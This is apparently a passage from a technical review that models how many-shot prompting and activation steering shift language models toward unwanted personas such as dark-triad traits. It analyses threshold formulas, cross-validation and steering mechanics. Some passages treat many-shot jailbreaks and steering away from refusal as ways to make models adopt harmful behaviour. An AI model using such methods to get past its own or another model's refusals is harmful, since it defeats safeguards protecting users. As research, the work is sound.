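Fitting this model to many-shot data with the number of shots as the response time would treat the experimenter's decision as the language model's behaviour. A version with a time limit sorts the trials into three groups (upper bound reached, lower bound reached, neither), but its formula is an infinite series, and it still needs a rule for how the undecided trials end. Ratcliff and colleagues faced the same problem with human participants in the response-signal task.

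### A head start that fades

If an intervention raises the example's starting point from −8 to −6, the probit in the fixed-sample formula rises by 2/(s√N), or 2/√N when s is 1. In a log-odds model without noise, where log-odds = z + vN, the log-odds rise by 2 whatever N is.

| Shots | Probability, z = −8 | Probability, z = −6 | Gain in probit | Gain in log-odds without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
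| 4 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 1 | 2 |
| 16 | 50% | 69% | 0.5 | 2 |
| 64 | 99.87% | 99.94% | 0.25 | 2 |

Both models predict that the threshold N\* moves from 16 shots to 12, so an experiment that recorded only N\* could not distinguish them. It would also have to compare the size of the shift in short and long prompts.

The diffusion model's predicted gains shrink steadily in probits but not in log-odds, where they are 2.8, 0.8 and 0.9, because log-odds stretch the extremes of the curve more. A researcher using log-odds could therefore miss this decline. Comparing how well each complete formula fits the data would be safer.

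The fading also depends on the noise growing with N. If starting points also vary, the gain is 2/√(η² + s²N), which is nearly constant until s²N becomes comparable to η². The fading appears only in rates taken over many prompts. For any one prompt, with its examples and question fixed, raising z by 2 raises the total by exactly 2 in either model.

### Where could the noise come from?

A language model's scores barely vary when the prompt stays the same, but this does not necessarily rule out a diffusion model, because in psychology too the noise term partly stands for what the modeller does not know. Bogacz and colleagues attribute it to "unmodeled inputs", and Howard and colleagues say that modellers usually treat the evidence as random when they do not know it in detail. Howard and colleagues also describe an experiment with moving dots that had no overall direction, in which the particular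 sequence of random dots still predicted the monkeys' choices better than chance. Some of the apparent noise was therefore in the display, and a researcher who had recorded every dot could have accounted for it.

In a many-shot experiment, the corresponding noise comes from the choice of examples. Two prompts with 32 insulting replies each may contain stronger or weaker insults. If the experimenter draws the examples independently, the accumulated differences have a standard deviation of s√N, as in the formula. If the examples come in batches on one subject, the noise could grow faster. If the experimenter uses the same examples for every question, the differences do not average out, and the measured curve is bumpy instead of shallow.

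The target question also adds variation. The starting point may vary because the model is less likely to comply with some requests than others before it sees any examples. The drift may vary because each example has a larger effect on some requests than on others. Neither kind of variation produces the s√N term. Published curves often combine the effects of examples and questions. *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification* (2025), for instance, plots the accuracy of small models against the number of examples, averaging over 1,200 tasks at each point. The averaged curve is smooth, but it does not separate variation due to the examples from variation due to the target question.

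Output sampling, the random draw of each token, also makes answers vary. *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026), a study of how people and language models interpret questions, drew 50 answers from each model for each version of a prompt. If a model's true probability of giving a particular answer is 50%, a percentage based on 50 answers has a standard error of 7 points. Drawing more answers would reduce that error without changing the probability.

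Output sampling happens once, at the end, so its noise does not accumulate over shots. Drawing Yes or No from log-odds L is equivalent to adding a random number to L and answering Yes if the result is positive. The random number follows a logistic distribution, which resembles the bell curve and has a standard deviation of about 1.8. So when totals are in log-odds, output sampling acts much like a varying starting point with η = 1.8, and it prevents the all-or-nothing behaviour at zero shots. The experimenter can reduce this noise by lowering the temperature, which controls how random the draw is. A temperature of 0.7, as in the study above, reduces the standard deviation to about 1.3. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so there is no sampling noise.

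The choice of examples is therefore the natural candidate for diffusion noise. To measure this noise, a researcher could build many prompts with the same question but different random examples at each of several values of N, and record the log-odds each prompt produces. If the drift-diffusion model is right, the variance of those log-odds grows in proportion to N. If the variance hardly grows, the log-odds model without noise describes the behaviour better, and the head start should not fade.

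Processing inside the language model might also change how much noise reaches the answer. *Node Classification in Networks of Stochastic Evidence Accumulators* (Poulakakis, Scardovi and Leonard, 2012) analyses n accumulators that receive independent noise and share their totals. Sharing did not change each accumulator's average total, which grew linearly, but it could reduce the variance to as little as 1/n of a lone accumulator's. A language model also processes evidence along many parallel paths. If these paths pooled independent errors in a similar way, the curve would be steeper around the same threshold. But pooling cannot remove differences between examples that affect every path alike.

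### Has anyone fitted the model?

No published study appears to fit a drift-diffusion model to a language model's choices as a function of the number of shots, although tools for fitting such models exist. In *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling*, Huang, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) present a neural network that can estimate the parameters of more than 14.6 billion versions of diffusion and related models without retraining, but they apply it to people's choices and response times. According to *Divide-and-Conquer*, fitting usually requires tens to hundreds of trials in each condition, each with its own response time.

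Some researchers have used a language model's depth or the length of its written reasoning as a substitute for response time. *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (2025) reads a provisional answer from each layer, derives a "time to decision" from the sequence, and compares it with human data. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) compares reasoning length with human response times. Reasoning length seems the more natural counterpart, since a reasoning model in a sense decides when to stop, but the text may continue long after the decision. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) interrupted models partway through their reasoning and forced them to answer, much like an interrogation test. The models wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change in the forced answer. A diffusion model fitted to total reasoning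 length would count all that text as time spent deciding. Both substitutes also measure the processing of one prompt, not the build-up of evidence over shots.

Other work studies evidence accumulation without fitting a diffusion model. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) estimates language models' integration kernels, which plot how much the evidence at each position affects the final answer. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) uses a Bayesian model to predict when a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, switches between memorising and generalising. In this model, as in Bigelow and colleagues' work, the evidence grows more slowly than N, and the switch comes where the two strategies have equal log-odds.

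The study closest to the Neyman–Pearson test is *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026), which examines whether small transformers approximate likelihood-ratio tests when they learn from examples in a prompt. The network's scores correlated only weakly with an average of the labels of similar examples, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that it computes such an average. In one of its two tasks, a partial version of the answer was readable early in the network, while the other task needed deeper processing. A single accumulator could still summarise the choices in both tasks, but the mechanisms behind those choices would differ.

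Psychologists' models of choice have also been fitted to large language models, but not to how their choices change with the number of shots. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) used a four-parameter model of risky choice. One parameter, choice consistency, measures how reliably a player picks the option to which the choice model assigns the higher value, so it captures some of the variability that noise produces in a drift-diffusion model. DeepSeek and one of the OpenAI models were highly consistent, while people and the other language models varied more.

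A fixed-sample fit would need much less data than these studies collected. It requires only the rate of the behaviour at several values of N, measured on prompts with freshly drawn examples; response times aren't needed. A researcher who also recorded the log-odds for each prompt could estimate the drift from their average and the noise from their spread, then test the predicted curve on longer prompts left out of the fit.

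## How well does the belief dynamics model predict the threshold?

Bigelow and colleagues call their formula the belief dynamics model. It covers changing a language model's behaviour either by putting examples in the prompt or by activation steering. In activation steering, a researcher adds a fixed direction, the steering vector, to the language model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). The magnitude m is the multiple of the vector that the researcher adds. A positive m makes the behaviour more likely, and a negative m makes it less likely.

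The formula is

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

where a, b, γ and α are fitted numbers. The first term is the effect of steering. The second, b, is the log-odds with no steering and no examples, and the third is the evidence from N shots. The logistic function turns the result into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−log-odds))

Some of the paper's equations put an extra minus sign in front of the log-odds, but only the ordinary form, without that sign, makes the behaviour more likely as evidence for it accumulates.

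### Where the evidence term comes from

The evidence is the log-likelihood ratio of the examples under the unwanted character versus everything else. Bigelow and colleagues compute this ratio with a rule from research on how people learn concepts, in which each answer that does not match a concept lowers that concept's log-likelihood by a fixed amount.

Every answer in the prompts matches the unwanted character, so the log-likelihood of the N examples is 0 under that character and −N times a constant under the alternative. The difference grows in proportion to N, so up to this point the model is an ordinary accumulator with equal steps. The rule depends only on whether an answer matches, so a chilling example counts the same as a mild one.

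The second assumption makes the steps shrink. Following the power law of Anil and colleagues, Bigelow and colleagues assume that the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the n-th example's answer, measured from its floor, is A/n^α. Adding this up over N examples, with an integral in place of the sum, gives

A/1^α + A/2^α + … + A/N^α ≈ A/(1 − α) × N^(1−α)

For a learner with equal steps, the total would be proportional to N. Dividing the earlier total by this one gives a discount of γN^(−α), where γ = A/(1 − α). Multiplying the equal-step evidence, N, by this discount gives γN^(1−α).

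The discount comes from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, whose threshold formula has the same form. But in that paper N is the number of training steps, not the number of examples in a prompt. The power law for loss during training is one of the best-documented regularities in the field. The evidence for applying it to prompts comes from the curves that Anil and colleagues and a few others measured.

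The plain Bayesian sum does not explain the discount, because it treats the examples as independent. *Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same term and attributes α to correlated observations, which partly repeat earlier ones. That is plausible for a prompt of similar questions about one personality trait, but α is a fitted number, and nobody has derived its value from how similar the examples are.

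### The threshold

Setting the log-odds to 0 and solving for N gives

N\* = [ −(a·m + b) / γ ]^(1/(1−α))

This requires a·m + b to be below 0. Otherwise the behaviour is already at least as likely as not without any examples.

For example, if there is no steering and b = −6, γ = 1.5 and α = 0.5, the evidence grows with the square root of N because 1 − α = 0.5. The threshold is then (6/1.5)² = 16 shots.

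| Shots | Evidence | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6.0 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 1.5 | −4.5 | 1.1% |
| 4 | 3.0 | −3.0 | 5% |
| 9 | 4.5 | −1.5 | 18% |
| 16 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 50% |
| 25 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 36 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 95% |
| 64 | 12.0 | 6.0 | 99.8% |

The first shot adds 1.5 to the log-odds, the sixteenth about 0.19 and the sixty-fourth about 0.09.

In accumulator terms, a·m + b is the starting point, and the evidence term acts as a drift that declines with each shot. The formula has no noise or absorbing bound.

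Small errors in the parameters can cause large errors in the threshold, because N\* depends on b/γ raised to the power 1/(1 − α). If b is −6.6 instead of −6, a 10% error, the threshold in the example rises by 21% to 19.4 shots. With α at 0.8, the same error would raise the threshold by 61%. The formula also gives a finite threshold whenever γ is positive and α is below 1, so it cannot describe a model that never adopts the behaviour, however long the prompt.

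The derivation is also odd in that it assumes the NLL follows a power law but produces probabilities whose NLL does not. In the worked example, the NLL of the unwanted answer falls from about 0.0025 at 64 shots to 0.000017 at 128, a factor of more than 140. A power law with an exponent of 0.5 would fall by a factor of 1.4. The difference would be hard to see on a plot of probabilities, where 99.8% and 99.998% look the same, but clear on a plot of NLL with logarithmic axes. It seems best to treat γN^(1−α) as a convenient curve with a reasonable motivation, not as a consequence of the power law.

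### The experiment

The main tests used five sets of 1,000 yes/no questions about personality. Three sets cover the "dark triad" traits (psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism), and the other two cover moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. In each set, the answer that fits the trait is Yes for half the questions and No for the other half, so a model that merely learned to repeat one word would get only half of them right.

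Bigelow and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B at 25 prompt lengths from 0 to 128 shots. They combined each length with 33 steering magnitudes between −10 and 10, most between −1 and 1. For every combination, they sampled 100 sequences of examples, each followed by a randomly chosen question, and recorded the probabilities of Yes and No. This gave 82,500 measurements for each model and trait.

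They then averaged the probability of the trait-consistent answer over the 100 sequences. Using 29 of the 33 magnitudes gave them 725 averages for each pair of model and trait, and they fitted the four parameters to these averages. Because the models adopted the traits quickly, many of the averages were on a long plateau near 100%. To keep the plateau from dominating the fit, they gave less weight to each of the crowded points for longer prompts.

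The choice of data sets favoured the formula. Bigelow and colleagues picked ones on which they expected models to reach nearly 100% within 128 shots, because they wanted to see the whole S-curve. Models often fall well short of that on harmful requests. Claude 2.0, for example, gave harmful answers to 39% of the requests about violence after 205 shots. The fits do not cover cases like this, where the curve is still low when the experiment ends.

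### How closely the predictions matched

Bigelow and colleagues used cross-validation to test the formula on data it had not been fitted to. They divided the 29 magnitudes into ten groups of neighbours, nine of three and one of two. For each group, they fitted the formula to the other nine groups and used it to predict the averages for the group left out. The table gives the correlations between predictions and measurements. A correlation of 1 would mean that the points fall exactly on a rising straight line when predictions are plotted against measurements.

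| Model | All combinations of shots and steering | Threshold N\* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The 2026 revision of the paper, which the group presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, adds further tests. In Llama 3.1 70B, which is nearly nine times the size of the main model, examples and steering again jointly affected the behaviour. In another test, which used traits that models already show fairly readily, such as an interest in science or music, the correlation was 0.87.

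The last extension tested sentiment classification instead of personality questions. The model had to label sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, but the examples in the prompt had the labels swapped, so matching the examples meant ignoring the labels' usual meanings. The correlation was 0.96, which suggests that the formula describes something general about learning from examples.

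Describing 725 averages this well with only four parameters is an achievement. It means that the curve in N keeps nearly the same shape at every steering magnitude and only shifts. A formula with one steering parameter would have fit poorly if steering had reshaped the curve in a complicated way.

### What the cross-validation left out

A developer would probably want to test a language model on short prompts, which take little compute, and use the results to forecast N\*, the number of examples needed to change the model's behaviour. The cross-validation did not test this kind of forecast, because it held out steering magnitudes, not prompt lengths.

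Suppose the group left out has magnitudes of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The fit still includes the full curves from 0 to 128 shots at magnitudes of 0 and 0.4. The shape of the curve in N is therefore already known, and the formula only has to place three curves between those two. Averaging the two curves would probably come close as well, and comparing the formula with that average would show how much the formula adds. Groups at the ends of the range are harder to predict because the formula has to extend beyond the magnitudes it was fitted to.

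The fits were also separate for each language model and each trait. The parameters for psychopathy in Llama do not predict the threshold for narcissism in Llama or for psychopathy in Gemma. Predicting those thresholds requires measuring their curves and fitting new parameters.

How hard would the developer's task be? The following three sets of parameters are invented for illustration, and the middle one is the worked example from above. All three give nearly the same probabilities in prompts of one to four shots:

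| α | b | γ | 1 shot | 2 shots | 3 shots | 4 shots | 16 shots | N\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −5.24 | 0.74 | 1.1% | 1.9% | 3.0% | 4.7% | 82% | 12 |
| 0.5 | −6.00 | 1.50 | 1.1% | 2.0% | 3.2% | 4.7% | 50% | 16 |
| 0.7 | −7.41 | 2.91 | 1.1% | 2.1% | 3.3% | 4.7% | 33% | 23 |

The three cases differ by at most 0.3 percentage points in their probabilities for short prompts, which an average over 100 sequences could easily fail to detect, but their thresholds range from 12 to 23 shots. Measuring the log-odds with no shots would help, since they are −5.2, −6.0 and −7.4. However, a forecast still depends heavily on α, whose effect is visible mainly in longer prompts.

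Arora and colleagues ran the kind of test that is missing here, forecasting small models' curves from the first 5% of each, though they did not try this formula. Their results show that a close fit to a whole curve is a poor guide to how well a formula will forecast from the beginning of one. They compared two versions of their Bayesian law, one that shares some parameters between tasks and a more flexible one that leaves them all free. When fitted to whole curves, the shared version had a typical error of 2.8% of the mean probability and the free version 2.7%. When forecasting from the first 5%, the shared version's error was 4.9% and the free version's was 18.2%.

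*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* tested a more demanding kind of prediction, which could also be tried on prompts. It estimated the starting point from how far software could compress each of the two strategies the network might learn, rather than fitting a free b for each condition. This assumes that networks tend to learn simpler solutions. The study also calculated directly how well each strategy predicted the training data. That left only three free parameters for saved copies of the network from 11 training runs, and the model predicted the network's behaviour almost perfectly, even in conditions not used for the fit. The model also predicted how the time of the switch would grow with the number of training tasks. The measurements mostly agreed until the last two points, where the network switched later or earlier than the curve implied.

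The equivalent for a many-shot prompt would be to measure b directly with no shots and estimate γ from the content of the examples. If both were fixed in advance, the formula could be badly wrong about N\*, so a correct prediction would be much more impressive.

### Why a high correlation is a weak test

The measured and predicted probabilities of the behaviour both rise with N in nearly every condition. Two curves that rise from near 0% to near 100% will correlate strongly even if one rises much later than the other.

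A predicted curve can correlate strongly with the true curve even when its threshold is wrong. Suppose the true threshold is 16 shots and the predicted curve has the same form but a threshold of 24. Over the 25 prompt lengths in the experiment, the correlation between the two curves is 0.97, but at 20 shots the true probability is 67% and the predicted one is 37%. If the predicted threshold is 32, twice the true value, the correlation is still 0.92.

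Much of the agreement comes from points that are easy to predict. In the worked example, the probability is below 5% or above 95% at 13 of the 25 prompt lengths, where almost any S-curve would be about right. The experiment is somewhat harder because steering moves the curve and the formula has to predict that shift. However, the curves at the strongest steering magnitudes lie mostly near 0% or 100%, which adds more easy points.

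Correlation also depends on how much the measurements vary. If predictions typically miss by 5 percentage points, the correlation is 0.99 when the predicted probabilities have a standard deviation of 40 points, but 0.89 when their standard deviation is 10 points. A model has less room to change on traits it is already inclined towards, so the correlation of 0.87 for those traits doesn't necessarily mean that the formula's errors were larger.

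The correlation for N\* is more relevant to the question because it compares the thresholds themselves, but it ignores scale. It would be 1 even if every predicted threshold were double the measured one, an error that would matter to a developer deciding how long a prompt to allow.

Arora and colleagues used a better measure, the typical size of the error divided by the mean probability. For the curve with its threshold at 24 instead of 16, this is 26%, which correctly indicates a large error. For thresholds, the most useful figure would be the ratio of predicted to measured N\*, along with how often it falls within, say, 20% of 1. The boundaries between the two behaviours that Bigelow and colleagues predicted follow the measured ones closely in their plots, but the correlations alone cannot establish how close the thresholds were.

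### The same formula on another task

Kowalyshyn and colleagues applied the evidence term to a task that had little to do with personality. They placed 16 ordinary nouns on a grid or around a ring and made a prompt by walking at random from each noun to one of its neighbours. The prompt listed the nouns in the order they were visited, without describing the grid or ring. To do well, Llama 3.1 8B (the version without chat training) had to continue the list with a neighbour of the last noun. In this task, N is the number of tokens in the prompt.

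They changed the formula in one respect that matters for jailbreaks too, by adding a floor and a ceiling:

p = p₀ + (q − p₀) × logistic( b + γN^(1−α) )

p₀ is the model's accuracy before it picks up the pattern, and q is its accuracy afterwards. In the original version, Bigelow and colleagues assume that the probability of the unwanted answer equals the probability of the unwanted character, which means that the character always gives that answer and the ordinary assistant never does. With p₀ as a floor and q as a ceiling, the assistant can sometimes give the answer by accident, and a model that has fully adopted the pattern can still sometimes fail to follow it. At N\*, accuracy is halfway between p₀ and q, which need not be 50%.

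Kowalyshyn and colleagues also mixed the two layouts in one prompt by switching between 100-token stretches of each. As the ring's share grew, the threshold for the grid came later. An accumulator would predict this, since a prompt of the same length contained less evidence for the grid. A version of the belief dynamics model with separate evidence terms for the grid and the ring fit the results much better than one in which the mixture changed only the starting point, even after a penalty for its three extra parameters.

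The fits were evaluated on held-out walks. This is a different check from holding out steering magnitudes, but it still does not test forecasts beyond the fitted lengths, because the held-out walks covered the same range of lengths as those used for fitting.

One of their fits ran into trouble. In the condition where the grid and the ring used the same 16 nouns, the baseline for the starting point went to −15, the lowest value that the search allowed, and would have gone lower. Kowalyshyn and colleagues mention this as a limitation and suggest widening the search. There may be a deeper reason, which follows from the formula itself. When α is close to 1,

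b + γN^(1−α) ≈ (b + γ) + γ(1 − α) × ln N

so the curve depends on the sum b + γ and on the product γ(1 − α). One can lower b by 10, raise γ by 10 and adjust α to match, and the curve will barely change. The data may then fix the threshold quite precisely while leaving the starting point almost undetermined.

This is less of a problem for Bigelow and colleagues, because they measured the models with no examples. At N = 0 the evidence term is zero, so the log-odds are a·m + b. Researchers should include that measurement if they want to interpret b as an initial reluctance and not just as a number that makes the curve fit.

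### What the averages hide

All the correlations for the belief dynamics model are based on averages over 100 prompts. In the worked example, the average probability of the behaviour at 4 shots is about 5%. Each prompt might have a 5% chance of producing the behaviour, or one prompt in twenty might already have changed the model's answer completely while the rest have had no effect. A developer who wants to know when the first failures will occur needs to know which is true, but can't tell from a curve of averages.

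The threshold of the average curve may not match the threshold of any single question. If half of the questions flip at 8 shots and the other half at 32, the average stays at 50% between 8 and 32 shots. With a greater variety of questions, the average might cross 50% at 16 shots even though few questions flip there. The fitted curve is then shallower than the curves for single questions, so b and γ describe the collection of prompts more than how the model responds to any one of them.

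Averaging also makes α hard to interpret. In the rough drift-diffusion fit to Claude 2.0, growing noise was enough to flatten the curve. Some of the fitted α could therefore reflect differences between prompts rather than a decline in the evidence from each shot.

Bigelow and colleagues recorded a probability for each sequence before averaging, so their data could show whether prompts change together or one at a time. The data could also give the average and spread of the log-odds at each N, which a researcher needs to distinguish a declining drift from growing noise.

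## Does steering move the starting point?

In the belief dynamics model, steering adds a·m to the log-odds, however many examples the prompt contains. Bigelow and colleagues interpret this constant as a change in the language model's prior, which corresponds to a shift in an accumulator's starting point. But the amount steering adds may vary with prompt length, and even a constant amount can come from something other than a shift in the starting point.

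### How a steering vector works

At each layer of a language model, every token has an activation, a list of several thousand numbers. Bigelow and colleagues took personality questions with an answer attached and recorded the activation of the last token in one chosen layer. They then averaged the activations over each kind of answer and subtracted:

d = average activation (answer fits the trait) − average activation (answer does not fit)

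The answer that fits the trait is Yes as often as No, so the difference between the two words should largely cancel, leaving something closer to the trait itself. To steer the model, the researcher replaces the activation v in that layer with v + m·d and lets the later layers run as usual.

The argument that this adds a constant to the log-odds rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents a concept as a direction in its activations. If so, a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation gives the log-odds of the concept:

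log-odds = w·v + k

Here w is a list of weights, k is a constant, and w·v means multiplying each number in v by its weight and adding up the results. For the steered activation this becomes

w·(v + m·d) + k = (w·v + k) + m × (w·d)

The part in brackets is the log-odds without steering. The product w·d is a number, a, that depends on the steering vector and the weights but not on v, so it doesn't change with the prompt. Steering therefore raises the log-odds by a·m whether the prompt has no examples or a hundred.

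Bigelow and colleagues also assume that the directions for different concepts are nearly at right angles, so moving along one barely affects the others. If d were exactly the concept's direction, a would be proportional to the squared length of d. But d is a difference of averages, which only approximates that direction, so they fit a to the data.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses a simplified language model in which the steering vector raises each token's score according to how much more probable that token is after texts that express the concept than after texts that do not. In a choice between two tokens, such as Yes and No, each unit of m therefore changes the log-odds by the same amount in every context. As m grows, however, most tokens related to the concept become more likely and then less likely, because the few tokens whose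 scores rise fastest take up a growing share of the probability.

Both arguments lead to a constant term in the log-odds, but neither shows that this term is a prior. Under Bayes' rule, the log-odds are the sum of a prior term and an evidence term, and a constant could belong to either. Bigelow and colleagues assign it to the prior because it is the same for every input, like an initial bias.

### What the shift does to the threshold

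The earlier example had b = −6, γ = 1.5 and α = 0.5, which put the threshold N\* at 16 shots. Steering changes it as follows:

| Steering, a·m | Log-odds with no shots | N\* |
|---|---|---|
| −3.0 | −9.0 | 36 |
| −1.5 | −7.5 | 25 |
| 0 | −6.0 | 16 |
| +1.5 | −4.5 | 9 |
| +3.0 | −3.0 | 4 |
| +6.0 | 0.0 | 0 |

The examples have to supply enough evidence to bring the log-odds up to 0. Without steering, this takes 6 units of evidence, or 16 shots. Steering by +1.5 lowers the requirement to 4.5 units, or 9 shots, while steering by −1.5 raises it to 7.5 units, or 25 shots. The decrease of seven shots is smaller than the increase of nine because evidence grows with the square root of the number of shots, so each additional shot adds less than the one before.

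With equal steps (α = 0) and the same unsteered threshold of 16, steering would move the threshold to 12 or 20, equally far from 16. With α = 0.8, it would move the threshold to about 4 or 49. The asymmetry in the main example is reversed on a logarithmic axis, which most published plots use, because the threshold falls by a factor of 1.78 but rises by a factor of 1.56.

### Starting point, drift or bound?

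An earlier threshold does not by itself reveal what steering changed. Steering could also increase the drift, so that each shot counts for more. In the example, raising γ from 1.5 to 2 while leaving b at −6 gives a threshold of (6/2)² = 9 shots, exactly the same as raising the starting point by 1.5. The rest of the curve differs:

| Shots | No steering | Higher start | Higher drift | Gain in log-odds, start | Gain in log-odds, drift |
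|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 1.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.1% | 5% | 2% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 5% | 18% | 12% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 18% | 50% | 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 50% | 82% | 88% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 25 | 82% | 95% | 98% | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Raising the starting point adds the same amount to the log-odds at every number of shots, while raising the drift adds an amount that grows with the number of shots and is zero when there are none. The two are therefore easiest to tell apart in a prompt with no shots. Strong steering makes the difference clearer, because a starting-point shift of 6 would bring the behaviour to even odds without any shots, which no increase in drift could do.

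Psychologists face a similar problem, and their experience is a reason not to assume that a bias lies in the starting point. People who make a long series of perceptual choices tend to repeat or avoid their previous choice, even when that does not help them. Earlier theories attributed this habit to the starting point. Urai, de Gee and colleagues (2019) tested that idea on six data sets in *Choice history biases subsequent evidence accumulation*. They used response times to distinguish a shifted starting point, which matters most in quick decisions, from a biased drift, which affects slow ones too.

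Urai and colleagues divided the trials into five groups by response speed and calculated, for each group, how often people followed their usual tendency to repeat or switch choices. This bias was still present in the slowest group, and only models with a biased drift could reproduce that. How often each person repeated their previous choice also correlated with their drift bias, not with their starting point.

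In a many-shot prompt, the number of shots has to take the place of time. Urai and colleagues use "drift bias" to mean a constant added at every step regardless of the evidence, whereas the drift in the table multiplies the evidence. If every shot favours the same behaviour, the two are indistinguishable. Neutral examples could separate them, because a constant would still raise the total when there is no evidence to multiply.

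*Persistent activity in human parietal cortex mediates perceptual choice repetition bias* contrasts two places where a brain can be biased. A bias in the motor system adds to the accumulated evidence without affecting how it accumulates, while a bias upstream of the accumulator acts like a change in the stimulus. Bigelow and colleagues apply the steering vector while the model reads every shot, so an upstream effect that grows with N would not be surprising. A constant effect is therefore more informative when it appears.

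Answers at different values of N cannot show whether steering moved the bound or the starting point, because they depend only on the distance between the two. Lowering the bound by 1.5 gives exactly the same curve as raising the starting point by 1.5.

Signal-detection theory, another tool from psychology, can at least separate both of them from a change in drift. It describes yes/no decisions with two numbers:

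sensitivity = probit of hit rate − probit of false-alarm rate

criterion = −½ × (probit of hit rate + probit of false-alarm rate)

A hit is a Yes when Yes is right, and a false alarm is a Yes when No is right. Adding the same constant to the probits of the hit rate and the false-alarm rate moves the criterion but leaves sensitivity unchanged. In an accumulator model, a change in criterion can come from a shift in the starting point or a bound, while a change in sensitivity suggests a change in drift.

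*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied this to the decision whether to act, such as whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room or a dangerously wet one. On a separate test of when a model should call a software tool, steering Mistral-24B towards action raised its rate of calls from 37% to 55% and lowered its criterion from 0.39 to −0.13, while its accuracy fell by about three percentage points. Training four models to imitate their own steered versions also moved the criterion, with no significant change in sensitivity. Training the models on the correct answers instead raised sensitivity.

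These results favour a shift in the starting point or bound over a change in drift. But the parallel with drift is loose, because the evidence in Dong and colleagues' test is a description of one situation rather than a series of shots, and the models responded to whether an action would help but hardly at all to how much it would help.

### Evidence for a constant shift

Bigelow and colleagues found that the probability of the trait-consistent answer followed an S-curve as the steering magnitude m increased, as expected if the log-odds rise linearly with m. In Llama 3.1 8B, this held for m between −3 and 3 on the dark triad questions and between −1.5 and 1.5 on the questions about moral nihilism and the meaning of life. They saw the same pattern at different prompt lengths, although in long prompts the behaviour was already so likely that steering could add little. The effect did not fade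 in the shortest prompts, as it would have if steering worked only through the drift.

The close fit of the additive formula to the whole grid of magnitudes and prompt lengths points the same way.

Bigelow and colleagues fitted only the additive formula, so their correlations do not rule out that steering also changes the drift moderately, alongside the shift. The two steered curves in the table above never differ by more than about six percentage points, and a difference that small could easily go unnoticed in a correlation of 0.98. Fitting a formula that lets steering change both b and γ would test this directly, and the existing data should be enough to do so.

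Other work supports the S-curve in magnitude. Taimeskhanov and colleagues predicted it from their simplified model, then looked for it in real language models using concepts such as joy, depression and evil. For each steering strength, they generated 32 texts from each of 12 prompts and had another language model judge whether the concept was present. Most of the curves were S-shaped, but some departed from that shape when steering made the model produce strings of punctuation instead of words related to the concept.

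A constant shift in log-odds may also explain why Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, found that steering away from refusal had a larger effect than steering towards it. They suspect that safety training had already pushed the models most of the way towards refusal, leaving more room in the other direction. The two effects could still be equal in log-odds. For example, a hypothetical model that refuses 88% of the time has log-odds of refusal of about 2. Adding 1 raises the refusal rate by 7 percentage points to 95%, while subtracting 1 lowers it by 15 points to 73%.

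### Where the shift breaks down

The log-odds change linearly with steering magnitude only over a limited range. Bigelow and colleagues found that at very large magnitudes, the probability of the trait-consistent answer fell back to about 50%, even in prompts with many examples. A shift in the starting point cannot produce this result, since a larger shift should only bring the probability closer to 0% or 100%.

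Part of the collapse probably comes from the way most language models normalise activations, which roughly means keeping their direction and resetting their length. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that a large enough added vector dominates everything else in the activation, so the output no longer depends on the prompt. On the personality questions, that would produce the 50% that Bigelow and colleagues observed, because an answer that ignores the question fits the trait half the time.

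The magnitude at which this happens varies between traits. In Llama 3.1 8B it was largest for narcissism, where small magnitudes also had less effect and the threshold came later. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the model has a weaker signal for narcissism, which would reduce the effect of both steering and examples. In the formula, a and γ would both be smaller.

Steering's effect also depends heavily on which layer researchers apply it to. Bigelow and colleagues first tried every second layer and found that steering usually worked in only one or a few. They then used layer 12 in Llama 3.1 8B, layer 14 in Qwen 2.5 7B and layer 20 in Gemma 2 9B, so *a* describes the effect at the best layer rather than a general property of the model. Ali and colleagues found that steering Llama 2 was most effective about 40% of the way through the network and had a weaker effect in larger models. They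 tested only three model sizes and one behaviour, so their results are weak evidence about today's large models.

Steering had no clear effect in one small model, phi-4-mini. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the model might represent the trait nonlinearly, that their method might have failed to find the right direction, or that the model might have no distinct representation of the trait. Each explanation is plausible, but a theory that can explain both success and failure this way needs a way to predict which to expect.

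Another result seems to count against the idea that steering and examples move the same quantity. If they do, prompts with many examples should produce good steering vectors, because they contain much evidence for the trait. Bigelow and colleagues computed vectors from prompts of different lengths and scaled them all to the same size. The vectors from prompts with examples had a weaker effect than the vector from a single question. Adding one example also changed the vector's direction abruptly. Bigelow and colleagues call the result counter-intuitive and do not explain it.

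A prompt and a steering vector may change the network in different ways even when they lead to similar answers. Heyman and Vandeputte found in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) that popular steering methods do not reproduce how prompting changes the activations. Prompting affects some tokens more than others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same amount to every token. Varying the steering strength from token to token came closer to the effect of a prompt and worked better.

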